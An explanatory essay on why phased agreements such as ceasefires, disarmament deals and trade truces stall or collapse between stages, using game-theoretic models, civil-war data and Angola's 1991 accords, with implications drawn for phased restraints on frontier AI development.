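# Why Phased Agreements Break Down Between Stages, and What That Implies for AI Coordination

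## What a phased agreement is and what must hold between phases

A phased agreement is one whose obligations fall due in successive stages, with later stages depending on earlier ones or on further talks. Warring parties use phased agreements for ceasefires, and governments use them for disarmament and trade disputes. A phased ceasefire often begins with a halt to the shooting and a prisoner exchange, and leaves troop withdrawals and the political settlement for later. Many phased agreements stop after the first phase. According to *The Peace Bargain* (Ellmanns, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2024), up to half of peace agreements in general fail within ten years. Phasing adds another weakness, because one party may have met its obligations between phases while another has not yet done so. Agreements to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) would probably also have to proceed in phases, and would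 have the same weakness.

### The parts of a phased agreement

Suppose two neighbouring countries, Upland and Lowland, have fought a short war. Upland has closed its dam on the river that waters Lowland's fields, and Lowland has seized the mountain pass that carries most of Upland's trade. The two governments agree on two phases. During phase one, which lasts 120 days, both armies hold their fire, Upland releases a fixed volume of water, and Lowland lets Upland's lorries through the pass. Phase two is due to start on day 150. Lowland will then withdraw its troops from the pass, and a treaty that the governments have yet to negotiate will permanently set each country's share of the river.

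A phase is a set of obligations that fall due together. The interim period begins when the parties have met one phase's obligations, or should have, and ends when the next phase takes effect. For Upland and Lowland it runs from day 120 to day 150, or longer if phase two starts late. Mediators sometimes use "interim period" more narrowly. In the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), it means the gap between signing an agreement and activating its provisions, when the parties prepare and set up the bodies that will carry it out.

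The trigger is the event, date or finding that starts the next phase. Upland and Lowland could choose a date alone, an event such as the signing of the river treaty, or a finding such as an engineer's certificate that the agreed volume of water has passed the dam. Suppose they choose day 150, provided the engineer has issued the certificate. They also need a default term, the rule that applies if they do not agree on the next phase or do not start it on time. It might extend the terms of phase one for sixty days, or allow Upland to close the dam again. Without a default term, each government will decide for itself what it still owes.

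Verification is how parties check that others are keeping the agreement, in this case with a gauge below the dam and observers in the pass. The UN department distinguishes monitoring, which is following compliance through observation and reports, from verification in the strict sense, which is establishing whether a particular act complied with the terms. In some early ceasefires, monitors can collect allegations but not confirm them. The department considers even a good system limited, because a ceasefire lasts only as long as the parties are willing to keep it.

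A guarantor is an outside party that agrees to monitor or enforce an agreement. For example, a larger neighbour might promise to station troops in the pass once Lowland's have left. Sources disagree about how much guarantors help. Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) found that talks to end civil wars usually failed unless an outside power stepped in to guarantee the result. The UN department describes such guarantees as having "a mixed track record". Part of the difference is that the department uses the word more broadly. Walter was writing about powers that agree to enforce a treaty, while the department also includes states that only send representatives to a signing ceremony and lend it their names.

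A spoiler is a person or group that acts to make an agreement fail. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 2000), a study of civil wars, reserves the term for leaders and parties who use violence to undermine a peace. The broader definition used here also covers a minister or legislator who blocks the next phase by lawful means. Stedman's distinction between inside and outside spoilers still applies. A militia that lives on smuggling through the pass, has signed nothing and shells the lorries is an outside spoiler, while a Lowland general who accepts the withdrawal on paper but keeps digging trenches is an inside spoiler. Stedman observed that inside spoilers comply enough to convince others of their goodwill but try not to weaken their own forces. During an interim period, they can be very hard to distinguish from partners who are merely slow.

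An agreement can also fail without ill will. A commitment problem arises when a party cannot make its promise believable because it will later gain by breaking the promise. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) made the idea standard in the study of conflict. Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, since war is costly and there is usually a settlement both sides would prefer. One answer was that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and reason to misrepresent it. The other was that governments may be unable to commit to a bargain that suits them both.

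Lowland's promise to leave the pass is an example. Lowland needs water most while its crops are growing. By day 120 the harvest is safe, Lowland still holds the pass, and it has less to gain from Upland's goodwill than it had when it signed. Upland can foresee this before it signs. The deal is front-loaded, meaning that one side, here Lowland, receives most of what it wants in an early phase. Reversing the order would shift the risk to Lowland. If Lowland withdrew first, Upland would have its trade route back and could leave the dam shut.

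### Why negotiators choose phases

Parties usually divide an exchange into phases because they mistrust each other, even though each phase creates an opportunity to stop. Page Fortna, writing in Good Authority as Israel and Hamas agreed to a phased ceasefire in January 2025, explained that each side in such a deal gives a little and continues only if the other cooperates. This limits what a party can lose if the other cheats. If the lorries do not get through in the second week, Upland can close the dam, having lost only two weeks of water. Small exchanges that go well may also build some trust. International IDEA's *Sequencing peace agreements and constitutions in the political settlement process* similarly advises that constitutions after wars often need to be drafted in stages where agreement and trust have to grow gradually.

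Some issues also cannot be settled when the agreement is signed. Upland and Lowland may need a year of hydrological study before anyone can propose a fair division of the river. More often the obstacle is political. Fortna's other reason for phasing was that a leader whose supporters reject the final terms can still sign a first phase, because it does not yet commit anyone to those terms. This gets an agreement signed but leaves the dispute for the interim period.

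Negotiators seldom prepare for disputes over how to carry out an agreement. Ellmanns and colleagues drew on interviews with 89 people who had worked in or studied peace processes, and found that negotiators had little incentive to discuss how they would implement a deal or pay for it. They focused mostly on getting the deal signed, and detailed questions about what came next could endanger the talks. The interviews also suggested that parties have to keep negotiating while they carry out an agreement, and that they had not planned enough for this. This matters even more in a phased agreement, because the text of a later phase may be little more than a promise to keep talking.

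Phases also let a party test its partner. Upland may worry less about whether Lowland's government is sincere than about whether it can make its general in the pass stop firing. Upland would find out within 120 days. Luc Chounet-Cambas's *Ceasefires* (2016) says that a party may accept a truce to find out whether the other side controls its own troops.

Madhav Joshi, Matthew Hauenstein and Jason Quinn found statistical evidence for proceeding by steps, in a study their university summarised in *Partial peace deals may facilitate comprehensive accords, offering roadmap for policymakers, practitioners* (2025). They compared 42 comprehensive peace agreements with 236 partial ones that parties had signed along the way. Parties that had signed more partial agreements went on to carry out more of the comprehensive one. Long negotiations that produced no partial agreements never did better than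 short ones. Joshi's explanation is partly that partial deals let parties try out particular measures before committing fully. The correlation does not establish this, because parties already inclined to settle would probably sign more small deals and also honour the large one. A partial agreement is also not quite the same as a phase, since it can stand alone without promising a later agreement.

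Parties also phase agreements because some relief cannot wait. Lowland's crops will die long before the lawyers finish a treaty. The UN department describes preliminary ceasefires as attempts to reduce violence and ease a humanitarian crisis while laying out a path to a definitive ceasefire. This sometimes succeeds, as when Ethiopia and Eritrea signed a cessation of hostilities in 2000 to make room for negotiation, then a definitive ceasefire that December.

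But urgency can serve other purposes. Chounet-Cambas points to the local truces in Syria in 2014, which government forces imposed on opposition areas after weeks of siege and starvation. The truces let the government move troops to other fronts without making political concessions, while the humanitarian gains were small and temporary. A party in that position wants only the first phase. Nobody could be sure of this in advance from the text of a truce, which is why the arrangements for the interim period matter.

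### Four questions about the interim period

Anyone judging whether a phased agreement will last until its next phase can ask who has already received what, who decides that the next phase is due, which terms apply in the meantime, and what happens if that phase doesn't start on time.

How much of the benefit each side could still lose matters more than a tally of deliveries, because the prospect of that loss gives a party a reason to go on. By day 120 the deliveries look even, since Lowland has had its water and Upland has had four months of trade. But Upland cannot take back the water, which is already in the crops, while Lowland can close the road at any time.

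The choice of trigger determines who decides that the next phase is due, but it may leave more open to dispute than the parties expect. Upland's engineer measures water at the dam, while farmers in Lowland measure what reaches the border. If both governments must approve the engineer's certificate, either can veto phase two. Parties can dispute even a fixed date. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026 that, according to Ammon News' *US-Iran 60-day deadline for wider deal expires* (2026), was to lead to a final deal within 60 days. As the period ran out, Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei denied that the memorandum set a mandatory 60-day deadline for Tehran, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran denies memorandum with US establishes 60-day deadline* (2026).

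Drafters think in phases, so they can easily overlook what applies between them. They may not specify, for example, whether Lowland must let the lorries through on day 130, or who polices the pass. The UN department warns that separating armed forces without interim security arrangements can leave a "security vacuum" for other groups to fill. It suggests joint patrols, or an outside force that both sides accept. Such arrangements are sensitive because they can seem to confirm the authority of whoever is in place. If Lowland's soldiers directed traffic in the pass for months, Lowland would begin to look like its owner.

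A default term answers the last question, what happens if the date passes. The UN department says parties are often too optimistic about how long their tasks will take, and it advises mediators to press for realistic estimates or a way to adjust the timetable. It also warns that undue extensions of interim arrangements can damage a ceasefire and the peace agreement around it. These two pieces of advice are in tension, and no default term is neutral between the parties. If the terms of phase one continue, Lowland keeps both the water and the pass and has a strong incentive to delay. If the whole agreement lapses on day 150, a week's delay over the wording of the treaty could put both armies back on a war footing.

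### Collapse, stall and rollover

An agreement that does not reach its next phase may collapse, stall or roll over. In a collapse, a party openly breaches the agreement. For example, Lowland's artillery fires on the lorries, or Upland announces that the deal is dead and shuts the dam. In a stall, there is no breach and no progress. No one fires and the water flows, but after day 150 Lowland's troops are still in the pass because the treaty is unfinished. In a rollover, the parties openly and repeatedly agree to extend the current phase to a new date.

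The trade truce between the United States and China shows that a truce can be extended while a complaint about compliance remains unresolved. The two governments reached the truce in Busan, South Korea, and it was due to expire on 10 November 2026. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an extension to 10 January 2027 while the two sides explored a larger deal, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported. Bessent also said that China was falling short on a pledge to buy certain American farm products. On 9 November China announced that it would continue suspending some of its trade measures, which put the extension into effect, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

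Some cases do not fit neatly under one heading, because governments can keep arguing about a deadline after the obligations behind it have broken down. Fighting over the Strait of Hormuz resumed within two weeks of the US-Iran memorandum, each side accused the other of violations, and President Donald Trump declared the memorandum "over" on 8 July. By the definition above, that was a collapse. Yet in mid-August Iran was still disputing what the text required, and Trump was still being asked about an extension, which he rejected, according to Al Bawaba's *Trump rejects extension of Iran memorandum as 60-day window expires* (2026).

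Not every stall is a failure. Fortna notes that some truces become permanent in practice with no political settlement, as in Korea. Ending the fighting may remove the pressure to make painful compromises, but it also saves many lives. Whether a stall is tolerable depends on what the parties left unfinished and whether one is growing stronger while the other waits.

### Three kinds of AI arrangement

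Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI systems. Three kinds of arrangement might restrain the development of frontier AI. Voluntary company commitments are promises that developers make about their own conduct without being legally required to. For example, six technology companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House in September 2026 (Joe Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026). A pause is an agreed halt to, or cap on, the development of more capable AI systems. Limits on compute would restrict how much computing power companies or states could build up or use for AI. All three could proceed in phases. For instance, company promises could later become law, or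 a ceiling on compute could tighten as inspectors learn to check it. Unlike the pass in the case of Upland and Lowland, the frontier of AI moves while the parties talk, so a rule that covers the most capable systems when it is signed may cover only less capable ones by the time the next phase is due.

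## The temptation to stop after a partner has delivered

By day 120, Lowland has received its water. It will withdraw from the pass only if it still expects enough from Upland to make withdrawing worthwhile. A simple game shows how much it must expect, and how that amount changes when two parties divide an exchange into more steps or wait longer between steps.

### A staged exchange, worked backwards

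Two parties each agree to give the other something worth b to the receiver that costs the giver c. Since b is larger than c, both gain if both deliver. They divide the exchange into n equal steps, T months apart, and deliver simultaneously at each step. A party that withholds its share still receives its partner's share at that step, but the breach ends the exchange. If both parties complete every step, then T months after the last one they begin a relationship worth R to each of them, whose value might come from trade, a peaceful border or a good reputation with other governments. Each month of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by D, which accounts for impatience and for the chance that the deal collapses for outside reasons. If D is 0.95, a benefit a year away counts for 54 per cent of its value today.

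At the last step there is nothing left to exchange. A party that withholds saves c/n and loses R, which is still T months off. So it delivers only if

D^T × R ≥ c/n

If b is 100, c is 60, D is 0.95 and the gap is two months, a single-step exchange needs an R of at least 66.5. The minimum falls to 16.6 with four steps and 6.6 with ten, because the last delivery is smaller and there is less to gain from withholding it.

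Each party also needs a reason to deliver at the earlier steps. A party that withholds early loses all the later steps as well as R, so the calculation runs backwards from the last step. In a four-step agreement, each delivery costs 15 and each completed step brings a net gain of 10. If the gaps are two months and R is 16.62, a party that withholds at the fourth step loses 16.62 × 0.9025, or 15, which just offsets the cost of delivering. The fourth step and everything after it are then worth 10 + 15 = 25. At the third step, two months earlier, that 25 is worth 22.6, well above the 15 that delivery costs.

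The table shows what a party would lose by withholding at each step, assuming both parties would perform all later steps. The exchange works only if every figure in a column is at least 15.

| Step | Two-month gaps, R = 16.62 | Twelve-month gaps, R = 27.8 | Twelve-month gaps, R = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 15.0 | 15.0 | 32.4 |
| Third | 22.6 | 13.5 | 22.9 |
| Second | 29.4 | 12.7 | 17.8 |
| First | 35.5 | 12.3 | 15.0 |

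Lengthening the gaps to six months raises the required R only to 20.4, and the last step is still the hardest to secure. With twelve-month gaps, an R of 27.8 would secure the fourth step, but the third needs 32.9, the second 42.3 and the first about 60. Once the gaps exceed roughly ten months, D^T falls below c/b, here 0.6, so the discounted benefit of the next step is less than the cost of the present one. The hardest step to secure is then the first, when most of the benefits are still years away.

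If R is zero and both parties know which step is the last, neither will deliver at that step. Neither then has a reason to deliver at the step before it, and so on back to the first. The same happens if R is positive but too small, say 12 in the four-step exchange with two-month gaps. Parties who understood this would never start. So when a real agreement stops halfway, either something has changed since the signing or at least one party misjudged the other's reasons to continue. Even a large R doesn't guarantee delivery, because a party that expects its partner to withhold will withhold too.

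### Deliveries that cannot be undone

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for small steps in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In his example, two parties each promise the Red Cross a million dollars on condition that the other does the same (Schelling, 1980). Each may be tempted to cheat if the other pays first, and fear of this can prevent any agreement. If they divide the million into small contributions, neither has to risk more than one contribution at a time. Schelling also recommended settling minor issues first for practice. A record of successful bargains lets a government propose a further one without looking too eager.

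Schelling warned in a footnote against using up the minor issues. If only the final disposition of all territories and armaments remained between East and West, he warned, even opening talks on it might become difficult. The Red Cross example has a similar weakness at its end, because no later contribution protects the last one. Making the last contribution tiny reduces the R required, but not to zero.

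Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, later studied two players who can raise their level of cooperation or hold it steady but can never lower it. If one player stops raising its cooperation, the other can punish it only by refusing to go further. Full cooperation in one move is therefore impossible, because neither player would have anything left to withhold. If players could reverse their steps and cared enough about the future, they could cooperate fully from the start. The case for gradual steps is thus strongest for deliveries that cannot be taken back, such as Upland's water.

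Their results depend on how costs and benefits change as cooperation proceeds. In the simplest case, each further unit of cooperation has the same cost and the same benefit until the task is complete. Cooperation is then possible only if the weight a player puts on the next period exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. In the exchange above that ratio is 0.6, which again limits the gap to about ten months. If the gap is shorter than that, two parties can keep an exchange going without any R, provided it has no last step and each delivery is smaller than the one before. With two-month gaps, they would hand over 33.5 per cent of the total first, then 22.3 per cent, then 14.8 per cent. They would never finish, but after ten steps they would have exchanged about 98 per cent.

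When payoffs change smoothly with the level of cooperation, the parties stop short of the best outcome, however patient they are. As they approach full cooperation, the joint gain from going a little further shrinks almost to nothing, but each party still gains appreciably by holding back. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, the best level of cooperation is 1, and players value a payoff in the next period at 0.8 times the same payoff now. They begin at 0.4 and rise towards 0.8 but never pass it. A disarmament deal that gets most of the way and then stops improving may therefore involve no cheating.

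How much the parties lose when a joint effort fails also depends on when they contribute. Admati and Perry's *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991) models partners who take turns contributing to a project and cannot recover what they put in. Some projects that would benefit them jointly go unfinished. If the partners instead pledge contributions, and contribute only once the pledges are enough to complete the project, the outcome is efficient. This suggests that parties should use a deposit or a conditional pledge instead of an irrecoverable delivery where either would work. Neither would work for some deliveries, such as a ceasefire, which cannot be held in escrow.

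A concession can be risky even before anyone carries it out. *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) models talks that either side can leave, in which each concession by one side improves what the other would get by leaving. This would happen, for example, if an arbitrator split the difference between the last two offers. Bargainers in this position concede gradually, because a generous early offer would benefit a partner who then left.

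Repeated cooperation can also make R grow. Chisik (1998) modelled countries that lower their tariffs in stages. As trade opens, firms specialise and invest in serving the partner's market, using capital they cannot easily put to another use. Each stage therefore increases what a country would lose from a later breach, and the countries can sustain lower tariffs than they could at the outset. This takes time between stages, which conflicts with the general advice to keep gaps short. It also requires the delivery to create something that a breach would destroy. For example, Upland's lorry drivers may come to depend on the pass, but Lowland's harvested grain does not tie Lowland to Upland.

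Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* treats cooperation as two linked problems, bargaining over a deal and then enforcing it. States that care more about the future have more reason to honour the deal, but also more reason to bargain hard and delay, since they will live with the terms for longer. A large R may therefore secure the deliveries of phase one while making the terms of phase two harder to agree on.

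Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) drops the assumption, made so far, that each party knows what the other wants. In its model, two partners decide how much to stake on their relationship, and neither knows whether the other intends to cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time. Partners who intend to betray reveal themselves quickly, and two who intend to cooperate can do so no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first.

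Watson's model and Lockwood and Thomas's deal with different dangers, so starting small in one need not conflict with shrinking deliveries in the other. Early on, a party may know little about its partner, so a small delivery limits what it can lose. Towards the end it knows its partner better but has little left to wait for, and keeping deliveries small reduces its temptation to stop. A sensible schedule might begin with a small trial, put the largest deliveries soon afterwards and then taper off. Neither model establishes this, since Watson's partnership has no final delivery and Lockwood and Thomas's players have nothing to learn about each other.

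If a trial is partly a test, some agreements that stop after phase one have served their purpose. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes Britain and France making ever larger concessions to Germany in the 1930s in the hope of satisfying it. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it was facing an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, and this better information made war more likely. Britain and France had already given up a lot by then, which is the argument for keeping the test small.

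### When a concession shifts the balance of power

In the staged exchange, the victim of a breach loses the value of one delivery and can walk away, but some breaches are much worse. *Rationalist explanations for war* gives the example of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot help them, because the victim of the first betrayal is dead and can neither retaliate nor receive R, however large it is.

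A less drastic version arises when one side is growing stronger. Robert Powell, a political scientist, considered two states dividing a stream of benefits when neither can bind itself to a future division. Each can fight to secure a share, but fighting destroys part of the benefits. Suppose state 1 is weak now and will soon be stronger. To keep state 2 from attacking, state 1 must offer at least what state 2 could win by fighting today. The most state 1 can believably offer is everything available now, plus whatever is left of the later benefits after it takes what it could then win by fighting. State 2 would not believe a larger promise, because state 1 would later do better by fighting than by keeping it.

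Let B be the value of all present and future benefits, and M₁(t) and M₂(t) what each state could secure by fighting at time t. Let δ be the weight on the next period. According to Powell, bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is the growth in state 1's power over one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states save by not fighting. War follows when the growth in power exceeds the surplus.

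Suppose the benefits are worth 1 each year and δ is 0.9, so B is 10. War would destroy a fifth of the benefits. At even odds each state could secure 4 by fighting, which leaves a surplus of 2. If state 1's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent next year, it could secure 6.4 then, worth 5.76 today. The shift is 1.76, which is less than the surplus, so a bargain is still possible. If the chance will rise to 90 per cent, the shift is 2.48, which exceeds the surplus, and state 2 attacks while the odds are even. If the same rise from 50 to 90 per cent takes four years, at ten points a year, the shift never exceeds 0.32 and the condition for war is never met.

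Powell showed that this condition covers several causes of war that seem different. A state that negotiates when it could strike first gives its opponent the chance to strike, which is itself a shift in power. Conceding something of military value also shifts power, and disarmament is the clearest example. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that commitment problems add to the risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans).

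Powell's condition depends on the speed of the shift as well as its size, which seems to favour small concessions. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, tested that idea with a model of two states dividing territory. In each round, one state demands some land, and the other gives way or fights. Whoever holds more land has better odds if they fight in the next round. If those odds change smoothly with territory, the states never fight, even though each concession invites another demand. The state that makes the demands, which need not be the stronger one, keeps each demand just small enough for the other to accept.

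This kind of peace can be ruinous for the weaker side. Fearon found that the initially weaker state gradually loses nearly everything when a little land greatly improves the odds of winning a war. When land affects those odds less, the concessions lead to a stable division. A party that agrees to small steps because each one looks harmless should therefore also consider where the whole series would leave it.

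### Where small steps stop helping

Some concessions cannot be divided. If Lowland withdrew half its garrison from the mountain pass, it might still control the pass. In Fearon's model this is dangerous because control of a pass or a river line can suddenly shift the military odds. Lowland might be content to leave if Upland promised never to exploit the high ground, but Upland could not bind itself to that promise. Even without such a sudden shift, if territory comes only in fixed units, a state that cares enough about the future will fight rather than give a dissatisfied rival a single unit, however small. Patience helps to sustain the staged exchange, but here it makes a state less willing to concede.

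Powell thought that Fearon overstated the danger from jumps. In Fearon's model, the losses from war become negligible beside the benefits as states grow more patient, so any jump can be enough to cause war. If war instead destroys a fixed share of the benefits, only a large jump makes fighting certain. If that share is a fifth, the chance of winning would have to rise by at least 25 percentage points. Powell also denied that indivisibility by itself rules out a bargain. Two states could draw lots for the pass, with the same odds as in a war, and both would be better off than if they fought, but they have no way to make the loser accept the draw.

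The four-step exchange is more secure if each delivery is smaller than the one before. With two-month gaps, four equal steps need an R of 16.6, but deliveries of about 42, 28, 18 and 12 per cent of the total need only 8.1. If the parties leave half of the total to the last step, they need an R of 33.2, twice as much as with equal steps. Negotiators have good reasons to postpone what is hardest to deliver, but doing so makes the temptation to stop greatest when the parties have the least left to lose.

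Small steps can even do harm when only one side still has to deliver. Suppose Upland hands over its whole share in phase one, and Lowland then owes deliveries that cost it 60. If Lowland delivers all at once and R begins two months later, R must be at least 66.5. If Lowland delivers in four instalments two months apart, R must be at least 78, because Lowland now waits eight months for it and Upland has nothing left to withhold between instalments. Taking turns is less of a problem than one side finishing long before the other. Lockwood and Thomas found that when players care enough about the future, they can do almost as well by alternating as by moving together.

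Every additional step also adds a gap in which an outside event can end the deal. With two-month gaps, a ten-step exchange takes 18 months from the first delivery to the last. If D reflects only such outside risks, the exchange has about a 40 per cent chance of reaching its tenth step, while a four-step exchange has about a 74 per cent chance of reaching its fourth. If R is 20, three steps are too few, since they require R to be at least 22.2, but four are enough. At the start, the four-step exchange is worth 47.8 to each party and the ten-step exchange 33.5. The parties therefore do best with the fewest steps that R can support, plus some margin if they are unsure how large R is.

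With year-long gaps, adding too many steps can raise the R needed. One step needs an R of 111 and three steps need 56, but four need 60 and five need 74. Ten steps need about 620, because R then comes ten years after the first delivery and has little influence on the decision to make it. Waiting may have other drawbacks. Powell notes that a state may choose war if deterring an enemy indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

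Short gaps avoid most of these difficulties. In Lockwood and Thomas's two main cases, the loss from having to proceed step by step disappears as the time between moves approaches zero. In practice, the parties cannot make the gap much shorter than the time they need to check the last delivery, so slow verification limits how many steps an exchange can usefully have.

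## The danger of disarming before the settlement is complete

If the agreement between Upland and Lowland broke down, each country would still have an army. The sides in a civil war usually cannot count on keeping theirs, because a settlement that keeps the country whole must leave it with one government and one army. Walter found that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did, and attributed the difference largely to this requirement.

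### Why armed groups hold back

Suppose a government and a rebel movement agree to share power. The rebels will send their soldiers home and give up the territory they hold, in return for ministries in a new government and places in a new national army. The government offered these terms because the rebels had soldiers who could fight. Once those soldiers have gone home, the rebels can't survive a surprise attack or punish the government if it withholds the ministries. Both sides can see this before they sign. If the government must also shrink its army, it has the same worry about the rebels.

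*Designing Transitions from Civil War* (Walter, 1999) describes how a group feels more vulnerable as it gives up weapons, so it reacts more strongly to small violations and becomes less willing to hand over the rest. It may keep its best troops out of the assembly camps as insurance, which can look to the other side like preparation for an attack.

Disarming in small, matched steps does not remove the danger. Weapons are easy to buy and hide, so a group can hand in some of its arms while keeping elite units on alert. Even a gradual schedule eventually leaves each group unable to defend itself alone, and an opponent that means to cheat can wait until then. Walter adds that even a plan that is 95 per cent safe may be unacceptable to a group that could be wiped out if it fails. A group could try to prove its good faith by disarming first, but that would expose it to attack. Less risky gestures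 prove little, because a group that plans to cheat can make them too.

A group that survives demobilisation may still lose its share of power. The winner of the first post-war election will control the army and the police, and the loser may never get another chance at power. Courts and parliaments are too new to offer much protection. Walter therefore expects groups to demand guarantees that don't depend on the vote, such as a fixed number of ministries, half of the new army or continued control of their home region. These guarantees can make a country hard to govern. Cambodia's two prime ministers shared power from 1993, but infighting paralysed their government, which ended in a coup in 1997.

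An outside guarantor can protect both groups while they disarm. Walter argues that a guarantor's promise to do this is believable only if the guarantor has its own interest in keeping it, has enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and shows its resolve, for example by stationing troops at the assembly areas.

### The record of 41 civil wars

Walter tested the argument on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The warring parties held serious talks in 17 of them and reached a settlement in 13. Eight of those settlements succeeded. Walter counted a settlement as successful if all sides had bargained over the terms, the opposition survived as a bargaining party, and the war stopped for at least five years. The other five, in Greece, China, Laos, Chad and Uganda, failed after the parties had signed.

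An outside state guaranteed the settlement in six wars, and all six settlements lasted. Of the other 11 wars with talks, only two ended in a lasting settlement, Colombia's in 1958 and Yemen's in 1970. Walter's explanation for these exceptions is that neither war had partisan armies to disband. Small bands of armed peasants fought Colombia's war, and Yemen's royalists had to negotiate with tribal sheikhs for fighters before each sizable operation. Once talks had begun, a military stalemate was the only other factor clearly associated with success.

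The guarantees varied widely. The United States stationed 14,000 troops in Lebanon in 1958, whereas Sudan's rebels in 1972 had little more than a personal promise of safety from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie. But Sudan's settlement also gave the south its own regional government and half the posts in the army's southern command. Walter found that agreements with weaker guarantees generally had stronger protections of this kind.

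These results are unlikely to be due to chance. If guarantees made no difference, the probability that all six guaranteed settlements would be among the eight successes is about 1 in 440. How Walter classified the cases matters more. In Chad in 1979, a neutral African force did not arrive as promised, and the new unity government broke down within months. Walter counts Chad as having no guarantee, but the parties had signed expecting one. Walter also counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although most histories date that civil war from 1975 to 1990. If Chad counted as guaranteed and Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a failure, five of seven guaranteed settlements would have lasted, which is still a much higher share than two of ten for the other wars with talks.

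*Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* (Walter 1997) used a stricter definition of civil war and extended the period to 1992. This left 29 wars, but again 17 had talks, 13 had settlements and eight succeeded. The totals match because El Salvador and Mozambique replaced Lebanon's two settlements. Both added settlements had UN peacekeepers, so the pattern still holds.

Outside states might also choose to guarantee only settlements that would have lasted anyway. Walter replied that guarantors entered both short and long wars, with both high and low death tolls, so they were not obviously picking easy cases. Settlements also stalled when peacekeepers were late and collapsed when they left early. These replies weaken the objection but do not remove it. A government deciding whether to send troops may know things that do not appear in a dataset, such as how the leaders behave in private.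 The parties also usually must agree to admit the troops. A group that plans to cheat has good reason to refuse, so accepting a strong guarantor is some evidence of good faith.

### Angola's election with two armies

Angola's government, led by the MPLA party, had fought the rebel movement UNITA since independence in 1975. The Soviet Union and Cuba supported the government, while South Africa and the United States supported UNITA. On 31 May 1991 President José Eduardo dos Santos and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, signed the Bicesse accords, which Portugal had mediated. The text, which the UN Security Council circulated as *Peace Accords for Angola* (1991), gave the two armies until 1 August to gather in assembly areas. Most soldiers would then demobilise, and the rest would join a new army of 40,000. Each side would supply half of the new army, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Angola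 and Peace*.

The parties kept to the date of the election but not to the steps due before it. The table draws on the accords, the United Nations' *UNAVEM's Mandate Adjusted* and the *Detailed Timeline* from the Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame project that tracks how parties carry out peace agreements.

| Step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Troops gather in assembly areas | 1 August 1991 | Seriously behind schedule in October 1991 |
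| New national army complete | Election day | 19 per cent assembled by 2 September 1992 |
| Old armies disband | Before the election | Formal dissolution on 27 September 1992, with demobilisation incomplete |
| Election | September to November 1992 | 29 and 30 September 1992 |

The election was tied to a date, which Dos Santos announced in April 1992 and Savimbi accepted three days later, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Detailed Timeline*. The vote went ahead even though neither side had finished demobilising.

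Demobilisation was also uneven. By 7 October the government had demobilised 96,620 soldiers, about 80 per cent of the planned number, and UNITA a much lower proportion. The Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization* gives an earlier count of 54,737 government soldiers, or 45 per cent, and 7,257 from UNITA, or 24 per cent. If these are shares of each side's own force, the government had about 121,000 soldiers to demobilise and UNITA about 30,000. If UNITA released few more after that count, each side would have had 23,000 or 24,000 soldiers left to demobilise by early October, although the government had started with four times as many. On these rough figures, demobilisation shifted the balance of power towards the side that lost the election. UNITA's demobilised soldiers also took up arms again after the vote.

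More than 91 per cent of registered voters took part. The MPLA won 53.74 per cent of the legislative vote and UNITA 34.1 per cent. In the presidential race dos Santos led Savimbi by 49.57 per cent to 40.07, just short of the majority that would have avoided a second round. On 3 October UNITA alleged massive fraud, and soon afterwards 11 of its former generals left the new army. The electoral council sent investigators to all 18 provinces, who found no conclusive evidence of fraud that would have changed the overall result. The UN's special representative, Margaret Anstee, judged the elections "generally free and fair".

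After the results came out, UNITA began seizing municipalities by force. Heavy fighting broke out in the capital, Luanda, on 31 October and later spread to at least ten provincial capitals and other towns. Each side blamed the other for starting it. By January 1993 the UN Secretary-General considered Angola to be back in civil war, and probably worse off than before the accords.

Until the vote, the agreement had seemed to be working. According to *Portuguese mediation and the peace talks*, many people had hailed Bicesse as a model for other countries, and the ceasefire had held extremely well despite some significant clashes in the summer of 1992. But neither side had yet been asked to accept defeat, so the ceasefire gave little evidence of what the loser would do.

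### A small mission with an early end date

The UN mission, UNAVEM II, had 350 unarmed military observers to cover about 46 assembly areas, plus ports, airports and border posts. It also had 90 police observers, later 126, and an initial budget of $132.3 million, according to Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation. *Background To The Angola Crisis* (2023) judged the UN contingent in Angola too small to control the process, and says the UN had sent ten times as many people to Namibia in 1989.

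The observers were few and had limited powers. Joint groups from the government and UNITA monitored the ceasefire, while the UN checked that these groups were working and helped them investigate complaints. The commission above them could rule on a violation only if both sides agreed. The accords abolished these joint bodies on election day, and the UN's mandate was due to end the day after the elections. The loser could expect little outside protection after that, when it would need it most.

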